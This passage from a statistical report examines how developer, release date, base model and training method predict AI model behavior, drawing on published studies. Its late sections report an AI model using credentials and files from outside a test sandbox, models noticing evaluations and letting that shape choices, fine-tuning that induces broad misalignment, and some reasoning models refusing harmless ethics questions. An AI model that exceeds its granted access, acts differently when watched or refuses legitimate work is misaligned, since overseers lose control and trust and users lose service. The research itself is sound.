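rate(i) = μ + a(d) + e(i), where e(i) has standard deviation τ(d)

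log τ(d) = λ + u(d), where u(d) has standard deviation ω

Here λ sets the typical spread among a developer's models, and u(d) is how far developer d departs from it. The logarithm keeps τ(d) positive. If ω is zero, every developer has the same τ, as in the earlier equations. If ω is very large, the analyst effectively estimates each developer's τ from that developer's models alone. Values in between partially pool the spreads, as the earlier equations did the averages.

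Statisticians call this a location-scale model, because it describes both the average and the spread. *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part I* (2025), a guide to a free statistics program, explains that standard meta-analysis assumes the spread between studies is constant and that location-scale models drop this assumption. Separate spreads are harder to estimate, however. *Simulations for estimation of random effects and overall effect in three-level meta-analysis* (2024) notes that a common variance can be estimated from all the data, while separate variances must be estimated within each group. With three models from a developer, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate.

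Suppose developers A and B each have three thoroughly tested models. A's models show some behavior in 70% of runs on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points between models. B's average 30%, with a standard deviation of 21. The typical developer's spread is 15 points, and ω is 0.5, so about two-thirds of developers have a spread between 9 and 25 points. Each developer then releases a new model. In 20 runs each, A's new model shows the behavior 40% of the time and B's 60%.

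| How the analyst sets τ | τ for A | Estimate for A's new model | τ for B | Estimate for B's new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all developers | 15 | 50% | 15 | 50% |
| From each developer's models alone | 3 | 68% | 21 | 54% |
| Partially pooled | 10 | 55% | 18 | 53% |

These calculations treat each developer's average as known exactly. For A, the choice of method changes the estimate by up to 18 points. Using A's own spread of 3 points, which comes from only three earlier models, would give the new model's results almost no weight. Partial pooling raises that spread to about 10 points, because three models can easily be similar by chance. For B, all three methods give similar estimates, because B's models vary enough that the new model's own runs get most of the weight under each method.

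Before the new models have any runs, both methods give estimates of 70% and 30%. The standard deviation is 15 points for both predictions with a common τ, but 10 for A and 18 for B with partial pooling. If a developer has only one tested model, its data can't show how much its models vary, so its τ comes from the other developers.

The equation for τ can also include covariates. *Meta-analysis with the glmmTMB R package* (2026) gives an example from education research in which the spread depends on the size of each study. For AI models, an analyst could add the time between a developer's oldest and newest tested models:

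log τ(d) = λ + κ × span(d) + u(d)

If κ is positive, part of OpenAI's larger spread in the strategic games may reflect its wider range of generations. But each developer provides only one data point for estimating κ, and six or seven are too few to estimate it well. A study designed to answer the question would test the same number of models from each developer, with similar sizes and release dates.

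### Claude's mark on benchmark scores

The studies so far concern behavior, but a developer's priorities can also show up in what its models are good at. Most benchmark scores rise and fall together. Among benchmarks that Epoch AI compared, the median rank correlation between pairs was 0.73. A developer's mark might therefore be visible only after the analyst controls for general capability.

Epoch AI's "Claudiness" analysis does this with principal component analysis, the technique Ruan and colleagues used. Epoch AI included benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. When a model had results at several reasoning settings, they kept the best one. They filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, giving closer ones more weight.

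The main component captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it measures something like general capability. The next component has to be uncorrelated with it, and these were its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work as an agent | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
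| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Visual reasoning about physics | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

The five models with the highest values are the Claude models mentioned earlier, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and o4-mini.

Epoch AI judged the component borderline by comparing its size with that of components from random data of the same shape. The analysts noticed the link to developers by looking at the models at each end of the component, and the size comparison doesn't test that link. Shuffling the developer labels among the models would test it directly. The lists also contain near-duplicates. Two of the five Claude entries are versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two of the five OpenAI entries are versions of GPT-4o.

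The missing scores are another concern. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, the analysis uses their scores to fill in the missing ones, which makes the models look even more alike. Repeating the analysis on a smaller set of models and benchmarks with no missing scores would show how large this effect is.

The pattern fits what Anthropic is known for, and the post's author thinks the company produced it on purpose by focusing on agentic coding. If so, developer would be a useful predictor for as long as the company keeps the same priorities. The five most Claude-like models span only about a year, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's index has since grown from 39 benchmarks to 59 and covers 264 models, so a new analysis could check whether later Claude models still stand out in the same way.

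## Grouping by release date: one-word answers from 105 models

Models from different developers may also resemble one another because they were released at about the same time. Developers who train models in the same year use many of the same web pages, including a growing number written partly by earlier models. They also read the same research, so a technique that works at one company soon spreads to others. Models tend to get larger each year, and popular training methods change, as in the shift since 2024 toward models that reason at length before answering.

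Release date is a proxy for all of these influences. It is easy to look up, even for closed models whose size is secret, but it helps with prediction only if different developers' models change in similar ways at the same time. A release-period term in a crossed equation assumes that every developer's models shift by the same amount in the same period.

Takemoto found no effect of release date on moral judgments, though nearly all of those models came from just two years. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) examined a much simpler behavior in models released over about five years.

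### Measuring how unusual a model's answers are

Parikh asked 105 models from more than 20 developers to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees, tools and cheeses, and to "pick a word". Each model gave eight one-word answers to each of the 96 prompts.

The answers were highly uniform. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools, and in 28 categories a single answer accounted for at least 80% of the total. When any word was allowed, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". An evaluator hardly needs a grouping to predict which tree a new model will name, because the average over all models already predicts it well. Grouping matters more for predicting how often a model will give unusual answers.

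Parikh measures this with a score called surprisal, which compares each answer with those of all the other models:

surprisal = −log₂((times other models gave this answer + 1) / (number of other models' answers + number of different answers in the category))

A model's score is its average surprisal, in bits, over all its answers. Adding one to the count keeps the surprisal finite for an answer that no other model gave.

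For example, suppose the other 104 models named 832 trees, of which 790 were oaks, and the category has 10 different answers. Oak has a surprisal of −log₂(791/842), or 0.09 bits. A tree that no other model named has a surprisal of −log₂(1/842), or 9.7 bits. A model that says "oak" seven times and names one such tree averages 1.3 bits in this category.

Each additional bit means that a model's answers are typically half as likely among the other models. Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conformist model, to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. The 53 models from leading US developers averaged 1.54, while six models that developers or hobbyists had tuned for a particular persona or style averaged 2.50.

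A relative score like this could create a trend over time by itself. If most models are recent, older ones may look unusual simply because they are outnumbered. Parikh checked this by rescoring every model against equal numbers of models from three release eras. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.986 between the old and new ranks.

### How a changing mix of developers can create a trend

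An obvious way to look for a trend is to average the scores of all the models released in each year. Parikh warns that this could produce a trend merely because the newer periods contain more models from conformist developers. In a made-up example, two developers release ten models each over two years:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1.2 bits (2 models) | 1.4 bits (8 models) |
| Developer B | 2.2 bits (8 models) | 2.4 bits (2 models) |
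| All models | 2.0 bits | 1.6 bits |

Each developer's average rises by 0.2 bits, which means its models become less conformist. But the overall average falls by 0.4 bits because the more conformist developer released most of the 2026 models, and this fall looks like a move toward conformity. The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

The solution is the method from Wheaton and colleagues for separating slopes within and between groups, applied here to release date:

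score(i) = μ + β₁ × average date(d) + β₂ × (date(i) − average date(d)) + a(d) + e(i)

β₂ is the within-developer slope, which measures how a developer's models change over time. β₁ is the between-developer slope, which measures whether developers with later average dates have higher or lower scores.

Counting 2025 as year 0 and 2026 as year 1, A has an average date of 0.8 and an average score of 1.36, while B has an average date of 0.2 and an average score of 2.24. The between-developer slope is therefore (1.36 − 2.24) / (0.8 − 0.2), or −1.47 bits per year. The within-developer slope is +0.2. In this example, 64% of the variation in date is within developers and 36% is between them, so a regression on date alone gives

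0.64 × 0.2 + 0.36 × (−1.47) = −0.4

The −1.47 reflects only which developer released more models in which year, because data from two developers can't show that release date contributed to the difference between them.

Partially pooling the developers while keeping a single slope for date still attributes some of the difference between developers to date. If the standard deviation is 0.3 bits both between developers and among one developer's models in the same year, the estimated slope is about 0.12 instead of 0.2.

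The right slope depends on what the analyst wants to predict. For A's next model, in 2027, the within-developer slope gives 1.6 bits, while the overall trend gives 1.2. But the overall average, which did fall, is the right measure of how varied the models on the market are.

### Release order within six lineages

To avoid this problem, Parikh looked for a trend within lineages. The analysis covers the 58 models in the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek lineages, which each have at least five releases in the census. Parikh subtracted each lineage's average before calculating the correlation, so constant differences between developers could not affect it.

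The correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27, so later models tended to give more conformist answers. A permutation test that shuffled the releases within each lineage gave a p-value of 0.042.

However, the mix of models can also change within a lineage. Developers sell models in tiers, such as small, fast models and larger flagships, and don't release the tiers in a regular order. Part of Gemini's decline, for instance, comes from comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with later Flash models. Parikh therefore separated the small models from the flagships and repeated the analysis within each tier. The overall correlation shrank to −0.12 (p = 0.42), and for flagships alone it was −0.06.

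The weak average hides clear differences between lineages:

| Lineage | Scores across releases | Correlation within a tier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.06 (GPT-3.5) to 1.24 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | −0.47 |
| Gemini | 2.11 (2.5 Pro) to 1.20 (3.8 Flash) | −0.89 (Flash models) |
| Grok | 1.82 (4.20) to 1.20 (4.7) | −0.60 |
| Qwen | 1.98 (2.5 72B) to 1.20 (largest 3.8 model) | −0.70 (flagships) |
| Claude | 2.29 (3 Haiku) to 1.00 (Opus 4.5), then up to 1.98 (Sonnet 5.5) | +0.40 (flagships) |

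DeepSeek's scores rose and fell with no steady trend. Claude's fell over its first nine releases in the census, with a correlation of −0.53. That decline partly reversed in generation 5, where Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 moved away from the usual answers, while Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stayed fairly close to them.

The Claude lineage also shows why tier matters. Its oldest model in the census, Claude 3 Haiku, is small and has the lineage's highest score. Without the two Haiku models, the correlation over the other seven early releases is only −0.18, which means that much of the early decline was a difference between tiers.

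The tier-controlled result doesn't rule out a common trend. A p-value of 0.42 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.2 for the correlation, which includes a moderate decline. But six lineages are a small sample of developers, and it is unremarkable that four of them declined, because at least four would fall about a third of the time if each were equally likely to rise or fall.

Leaving out Claude gives a much stronger tier-controlled correlation of −0.40 (p = 0.014). Parikh cautions that this exclusion was made after seeing the data. Dropping the lineage that goes most against a trend always makes the trend look stronger, and an analyst could have dropped any of the six. Multiplying the p-value by six, a simple correction for that choice, gives 0.08.

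The shuffling test may also overstate the evidence because it assumes that, without a trend, every order of releases is equally likely. Developers often build a model by modifying the previous one. If each release has the same habits as the one before it, apart from small random changes, scores can drift in one direction for several releases without any lasting cause.

Parikh concludes that four of the six lineages declined, Claude reversed, and no general law holds across the census. An evaluator should therefore give each lineage its own slope for date, partially pooled with the others, instead of assuming one slope for the whole industry.

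### What changed between releases

Even in the lineages where scores declined, time itself may explain little of the decline, and reasoning could explain some of it. Among 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average score was 1.54 bits at the default settings and 2.10 bits without reasoning. This 0.56-bit gap is about two-thirds of the decline from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol. If newer models reason by default and older ones don't, an evaluator would do better to include the reasoning setting in the equation than to rely on the release date.

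Shared training data is another possible explanation. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with published training stages, never picked "serendipity" in 199 tries. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, it picked the word 14% of the time. The fine-tuning data contain an artificial random-word tool that returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. Parikh treats this as a correlation, not a demonstrated cause, but it suggests how one habit could spread among models whose developers use similar data.

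Later training can also separate models built on the same base model. DeepSeek V3-0324 scores 1.61, while DeepSeek V3.2, which shares its base model, scores 3.23, the third-highest score in the census. The two differ mainly in how much their repeated answers vary. V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 categories, while V3.2 did so in 7. When Parikh reduced the randomness of the models' answers by setting the temperature to zero, the scores moved closer together, to 1.48 and 2.03.

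### Predicting the next release

Five generation-5 Claude models have an earlier model in the same product line (Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1), which allows a small test of how well a lineage's history predicts its next release. Using each model's immediate predecessor as the prediction gives an average error of 0.46 bits, compared with 0.24 bits when the prediction is 1.38 bits, the average of the nine Claude models from before generation 5.

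Grouping by release period would have made little difference, because the newest generations in the other five lineages also average about 1.4 bits. That prediction is very close to the 1.35 bits for Opus 5.5 but far below the 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5. Neither the developer's record nor models from the same period would have helped predict the difference between these two Claude models.

A new model's relatives can help predict which rare answers it will give, even when they are a poor guide to how many. Parikh compared the rare answers of 93 models that have at least one relative in the census. For 56 of them, the model with the most similar rare answers was a relative. About 43 would be expected from how often each model avoids the common answer and how obscure its alternatives are.

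Rates of misbehavior can change much more abruptly than word choices. In tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Using the older model's rate to predict the newer one's would have overestimated it by 36 percentage points.

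The two models came out only five months apart. Mythos 5 was released on June 9, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced it as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9, the date of *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 between them, on September 1, so the change may have come in one step or two.

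Part of the fall could reflect how the newer model reacts to tests. In a separate audit, Anthropic's investigators looked for transcripts in which a model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that they found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, and that Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changed behavior. The audit used different situations from the sandbox tests, so its figures can't show how much of the drop in those tests would carry over to real use.

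A little direct testing would have been enough to correct the forecast for results on the same sandbox tests. An evaluator running 20 scenarios would see at most one case less than 0.1% of the time if the rate were 39%, but about 87% of the time if it were 3.1%.

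## Varying training method and base model separately

Parikh's census included two DeepSeek models that share a base model but give very different answers, so later training can matter a lot. To measure how much the base and the later training each contribute, researchers need models that combine several bases with several training methods in many combinations. DeepSeek created part of such a set in January 2025. It fine-tuned six smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen line and two from Meta's Llama line, on solutions that its reasoning model R1 had written to many problems.

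### Why the R1 distilled models don't fit in a tree

An analyst who nests groups has to put each model on a single branch. The R1-distilled version of Llama 8B, for example, could go under Meta or DeepSeek. Filing it under Meta puts it next to Meta's own Llama 8B chat model, which has the same base, but far from the Qwen versions distilled from the same teacher. Filing it under DeepSeek puts it next to DeepSeek V3, which has a different base and is about 80 times larger.

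The crossed equation avoids this choice by giving the base and the training method a term each:

log-odds(i) = μ + g(b) + c(t) + h(b, t) + e(i)

Here g(b) is the deviation of base model b from the average, and the interaction h(b, t) is the effect specific to using training method t on that base. The other terms are the same as in the earlier crossed equation.

The smallest useful grid has two bases and two methods. An "instruct" model is the ordinary chat version that the base's own developer released.

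| | Instruct | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | A | B |
| Llama | C | D |

B and C differ in both base model and training method, so their results alone can't separate the two effects. Adding A separates them if the effect of distillation is the same on both bases. In that case, B − A is the effect of distillation, C − A is the difference between the bases, and the predicted result for D, the untested model, is B + C − A. Only testing D can reveal an interaction between base and method, which is measured by (D − C) − (B − A).

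In a larger grid, the analyst can estimate g and c if the filled cells are connected, meaning one can get from any filled cell to any other by moving along rows and columns and stopping only at filled cells. With five bases and four methods, eight well-placed cells are enough. Estimating every interaction requires all 20. It also requires more than one model per cell, such as models from two training runs with different random seeds, because otherwise h and e cannot be separated.

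### Reasoning training on five bases

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared instruct models with reasoning models that developers had made by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, reinforcement learning or distillation. Their 15 main models fill 14 of the 20 cells:

| Base | Instruct | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
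| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1 | – | 2 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |

The empty cells distort the paper's averages for each method because the averages cover different base models. In one test, models continued 1,200 passages that invite offensive text, and software scored the toxicity of the results from 0 to 100. The average was 17.7 for instruct models, 41.9 for supervised fine-tuning, 31.4 for reinforcement learning and 20.3 for distillation. By these averages, supervised fine-tuning raises toxicity by 24 points and reinforcement learning by 14. When each model is compared with the instruct model on its own base, the increases are 18 points for supervised fine-tuning, 22 for reinforcement learning and 0.3 for distillation. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change order because two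 of the three reinforcement-learning models share the Qwen3 4B base, whose instruct version scored only 8.6.

Each of the three Qwen2.5 bases has an instruct, a supervised and a distilled model, so together they form a complete grid of nine models. The next table gives results for these and for Llama, and each cell lists instruct, supervised and distilled in that order. The ethics questions ask whether an everyday action is wrong, and there is no good reason to refuse them. In the stereotyping test, the instructions tell the model that it hates a particular group.

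| Base | Refuses harmless ethics questions | Gives stereotyped answers | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0%, 100%, 50% | 5%, 14%, 23% | 12, 40, 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0%, 72%, 16% | 1%, 1%, 2% | 33, 41, 16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2%, 76%, 21% | 65%, 62%, 54% | 27, 44, 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1%, –, 41% | 79%, –, 22% | 8, –, 20 |

An analysis of variance on the nine Qwen models divides the differences as follows. Because each cell has only one model, the last column combines the interaction with differences between individual models.

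| Behavior | Training method | Base | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless questions | 90% | 6% | 3% |
| Stereotyped answers | 0.2% | 96% | 4% |
| Toxicity | 74% | 6% | 20% |

Refusals vary with the training method and stereotyping varies with the base model, so the right grouping for predicting a new model depends on the behavior. However, the three Qwen bases differ mainly in size and all come from one company. Llama doesn't fit the stereotyping pattern, because its distilled version gave stereotyped answers 57 points less often than its instruct version, while the change for the Qwen bases was between −11 and +18 points.

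### When a method sets a level instead of adding a shift

Toxicity has the largest leftover share because distillation moved the score in both directions. It rose by 11 points for Qwen 1.5B and 12 for Llama, but fell by 17 for Qwen 7B and 5 for Qwen 14B. The instruct models scored between 8 and 33, and the distilled models scored between 16 and 23.

An equation that adds a fixed effect of distillation to each base fits these scores poorly. Distillation lowered the score by an average of 3.5 points across the three Qwen bases, so the equation predicts 8.1 − 3.5 = 4.6 for the distilled Llama model. Averaging the three distilled Qwen models predicts 20.5, and the actual score was 19.7. Ignoring the base worked better here than adjusting for it, though this is a single prediction.

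The models' histories help explain why. DeepSeek made these four distilled models from pretrained bases, two of them specialized in mathematics, rather than from the instruct models. An instruct model is therefore more like a sibling of the distilled model than its parent, so there is little reason to expect the distilled model to inherit the instruct model's toxicity.

The estimated effect of reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Kini and colleagues compare DeepScaleR, the reinforcement-learning model on the 1.5B base, with the Qwen instruct model and find that it is 11.7 points more toxic. But DeepScaleR's developers started from the R1 distilled model. The distilled model and DeepScaleR have similar toxicity (23.3 and 23.6), refusal rates (50% and 46%) and stereotyping rates (23% and 20%), so nearly all of the 11.7-point difference was already present before reinforcement learning.

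The supervised and distilled categories also overlap. The study's supervised models, called s1.1, learned from about a thousand solutions written by R1, so they are distilled models too. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on about 800,000 examples and used different starting models. The average refusal rates of 83% for the supervised models and 29% for the distilled Qwen models therefore come from different versions of the same basic method.

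Some of those refusals may just be failures to give one of the two permitted answers. The 1.5B supervised model refused every ethics question when it saw no examples and none when it saw five, perhaps because the examples showed it how to answer. In the two larger supervised models, though, examples made refusals more common.

Training method is therefore a useful grouping only if the label specifies the starting model, the model that wrote the training examples and the number of examples. A regression covariate like Takemoto's, which records only whether a model reasons, omits all three.

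### The same fine-tuning on different models

Researchers who do the training themselves can control these details. Many have done so to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behavior causes misbehavior on unrelated topics. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to recommend violence in answers unrelated to programming.

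In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. The copies then completed 240 sentences such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each completion's alignment from 0 to 10. They measured emergent misalignment as the secure copy's average rating minus the insecure copy's, which removes the effect of training on code in general.

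Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, had a significant gap in both of two training runs with different seeds. Three others had a significant gap in only one run. Larger models tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.67 across all 13 models (p = 0.012). Schreiber and Goldstein warn that this correlation could be due to DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, or to differences between model families.

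Comparisons within families give some support for size as an explanation. The average gap for Qwen3 models is 0.0 at 4 billion parameters, 0.5 at 30 billion and 1.1 at 235 billion. For Llama it rises from 0.1 at 8 billion to 0.8 at 70 billion. It also rises for GPT-OSS, from −1.0 at 20 billion to 0.2 at 120 billion, but this is not a rise in misalignment. DeepSeek has only one size. The result also depends on counting all of a model's parameters, because DeepSeek-V3.1 uses fewer parameters for each token than Llama 70B.

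Having two runs per model makes it possible to estimate e(i) separately from the interaction. Two runs of the same model differ with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, while the models' true gaps differ with a standard deviation of about 1.2. Four of the networks were tested both as a pretrained base and as a chat model, which forms a small crossed grid:

| Network | Gap for the base model | Gap for the chat model |
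|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Llama 70B | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Llama 8B | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Chat training was associated with a gap 1.9 points larger for DeepSeek and 1.5 points smaller for Llama 70B. The two effects differ by about 3.5 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.75, so different seeds are unlikely to explain the difference. This looks like a real interaction, though the two Llama 70B models come from different releases (3.1 and 3.3). An evaluator couldn't have predicted the effect of DeepSeek's chat training from the effect of Meta's.

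The training data mattered even more. When reckless medical advice replaced insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, and the correlation between misalignment and model size rose to 0.90. This is good evidence that size matters in these models. But medical advice resembles the subject of the test's questions about harm, so part of the effect may be the trained behavior itself.

Stopping training earlier would have avoided misalignment in five of the seven runs where insecure code caused it, while keeping at least 90% of the coding behavior. Every model trained for the same number of steps, at a learning rate chosen separately for each, so some of the apparent effect of size could come from larger models reaching the harmful stage sooner.

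### A complete grid of models and training data

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an ideal crossed design with its EMERGE benchmark. The researchers trained eight open models on each of 13 harmful data sets, filling all 104 cells. Nearly every data set has a control with the same prompts and good answers. The researchers tested the models for eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and discrimination, using questions outside the subject of the training data.

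Their measure is the share of the available room by which a model got worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5. A model's susceptibility is its average shift over behaviors and data sets. The last column below shows how much each model learned to make up facts from training data that taught this behavior directly.

| Model | Release | Susceptibility | Shift in the trained behavior |
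|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | December 2025 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | March 2025 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | March 2025 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | April 2025 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Size doesn't predict susceptibility here. The rank correlation is −0.12, and the models within each same-generation pair (Gemma 3 and Qwen3) differ by no more than 0.04 despite a threefold or fourfold difference in size. This conflicts less with Schreiber and Goldstein than it seems to, because the only models they found consistently affected have more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in EMERGE has 70 billion. Eight models are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

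Family is no better as a predictor across model generations. The Qwen models range from zero to 0.24. Llama and Ministral have one model each, so their high values could reflect the whole family or only that model.

Recency looks more promising, since the two newest models are the least susceptible. But the third newest, Ministral, is the most susceptible of all, and the rank correlation with release date is only about −0.5, which is not significant with eight models. The last column raises a more serious doubt. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 barely learned the behavior that the data set was meant to teach, so there was little for them to generalize. Domingues and colleagues suggest an explanation for Qwen3.8. They trained small add-on components called LoRA adapters instead of the whole network, and in this model the adapters reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers. A different way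 of fine-tuning might have had more effect. (The check is rough, as only 23 questions about made-up facts fell outside the training subjects.)

An evaluator would do better to use a model's own record on other harmful data sets. The eight models generally ranked in a similar order from one data set to another, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 between pairs of data sets. The lowest correlation, 0.33, was between bad mathematics and bad medical advice. Most of the variation in the rankings is therefore a general difference between models, which the additive part of the crossed equation can capture. The exceptions could be interactions or luck, and the grid can't distinguish the two because the researchers trained only one model per cell.

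### Forecasting misbehavior from the training data

To give a specific prediction for a model and a data set that are both new, a grid needs measured properties of each, not just row and column labels. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test with 17 models, 32 data sets and 16 kinds of misbehavior, or "failure modes". Before a model is trained on a data set, the forecaster has to estimate the probability that the training will make the model significantly worse in a given way.

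Their best method is a logistic regression:

log-odds(worse) = w₀ + w₁ × α(f) + w₂ × γ(D, f) + w₃ × B(D) + w₄ × r(M, f)

- α(f) is how often failure mode f emerged in earlier training runs.
- γ(D, f) is a rating by an AI model, which reads data set D and judges how coherently it pushes toward f.
- B(D) is the highest such rating for the data set across all failure modes.
- r(M, f) is how often model M already showed the behavior before training.

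They fitted the regression on the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using data sets that were also left out of the fitting. Given a random case that got worse and a random case that didn't, the regression assigns the first a higher probability of getting worse about 80% of the time. Leading AI models that forecast from the description alone scored between 48% and 65%, where 50% is chance. The regression also beat an AI forecaster that was given the same data's effects on weaker models.

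The regression's probabilities are only moderately informative. About 22% of the test cases got worse, so always predicting 22% would give an average squared error of 0.172. The regression's error was 0.134, about a fifth lower.

Nearly all of the predictive power comes from B(D), and the model's own starting rate adds little. Chen and colleagues found that the data set explains more of the outcome than the model or the failure mode does. Models can still differ substantially, because the data sets in that study range from harmless questions about astronomy to examples written to teach deception, and this wide range makes differences between models look small. In EMERGE, where every data set was harmful, susceptibility ran from zero to 0.57. The share of variance that a grouping explains depends on which groups the researchers included.

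The equation also has no interaction term between model and data. It gives the same forecast for any two models that start with the same rate of misbehavior and train on the same data, so it couldn't have predicted that Ministral would be far more susceptible than Qwen3.8. And it forecasts answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match behavior in conversation. When the researchers used its ratings to remove suspicious examples from a real training set, the resulting models usually chose fewer bad answers, but an audit with Petri found little benefit over keeping all the data.

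### Grids that outsiders can't fill

This evidence comes mainly from open models, most of them small. Kini and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, and those in EMERGE have at most 70 billion. Closed developers don't publish comparable grids. Outsiders usually see one finished model at a time, and it may differ from its predecessor in base model, training data and training method at once. No one outside OpenAI or Anthropic can apply one company's training to the other's base model.

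Fine-tuning services fill only a small part of the gap. Schreiber and Goldstein write that GPT-4o was the only closed model they could include, because Anthropic and Google offer no such service. OpenAI's service returned only the final model, so they couldn't look for an earlier stopping point as they had with the open models. They could only lower the learning rate, and setting it to 3% of its default removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. A developer could fill many more cells of its own grid, because it has the base model and every intermediate version, and can repeat a training run with a different seed.

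## Measured similarity and shared ancestry in place of fixed groups

Developers rarely disclose how they trained closed models, but anyone with access to two models can measure how similar their answers are. An analyst can use these measurements instead of group labels, which treat all members of a group as equally related. An analyst who groups models by developer, for example, assumes that GPT-5.5 is no closer to GPT-5.4 than to GPT-3.5, and that models from different developers have nothing in common beyond the overall average.

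### Covariance from distance

The alternative gives each model i its own deviation u(i) from the overall average and assumes that models a short distance apart have similar deviations:

covariance of u(i) and u(j) = τ² × e^(−λ × d(i, j))

Here d(i, j) is the measured distance between the two models, τ² is the variance of true rates across all models, and λ sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. Dividing the covariance by τ² gives the correlation, which is 1 at a distance of zero and approaches zero for very distant models. Grouping models by developer amounts to using only two distances, a short one between models from the same developer and an infinite one between all others.

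Suppose all models average 40% on some behavior, τ is 20 points and λ is 0.25. An analyst wants to predict an untested model, N, from two thoroughly tested ones. Model A has a rate of 60% and is at a distance of 1 from N. Model B has a rate of 20% and is at a distance of 3 from both N and A. The correlations are therefore 0.78 between N and A, and 0.47 for the other two pairs. The weights on A and B solve two equations:

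w(A) + 0.47 × w(B) = 0.78

0.47 × w(A) + w(B) = 0.47

The solution gives A a weight of 0.72 and B a weight of 0.13. A is 20 points above average and B is 20 points below, so the prediction for N is 40 + 0.72 × 20 − 0.13 × 20, or about 52%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. An analyst who put all three models in one family would give A and B equal weights, so their deviations would cancel and the prediction would be 40%, with a standard deviation of about 15 points.

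Using distances also prevents double counting. Suppose someone releases a near-copy of A that also has a rate of 60%. The family equation counts it as a third relative, which raises the prediction for N to about 45%. The distance equation splits A's weight between A and the near-copy, so it still predicts 52%.

If A had only 20 runs, its sampling variance would lower its weight, as in ordinary partial pooling. But λ must also be estimated, and a dozen models provide little information about it.

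### What linguists gained from trees

Linguists have a similar problem, because languages with a common ancestor resemble one another. A survey of 400 languages therefore contains far fewer than 400 independent cases. *Phylogenetic typology* (Jäger and Wahle, 2021) describes several responses. One is to keep a single language per family, much as one study of AI models kept a single model per series. Another is to give each family a random effect. Tree-based methods, which come from biology, use the whole family tree, including its branch lengths.

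Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, explains why family effects capture only part of the dependence between languages. Under family effects, Spanish and Portuguese count as no more alike than Spanish and Greek, since all three are Indo-European. The assumed degree of resemblance is also the same in every family, although the Mongolic languages diverged 700 to 800 years ago and the Afro-Asiatic ones more than 10,000 years ago. AI model families vary similarly, from Takemoto's broad ones to the much narrower ones in scaling-law research.

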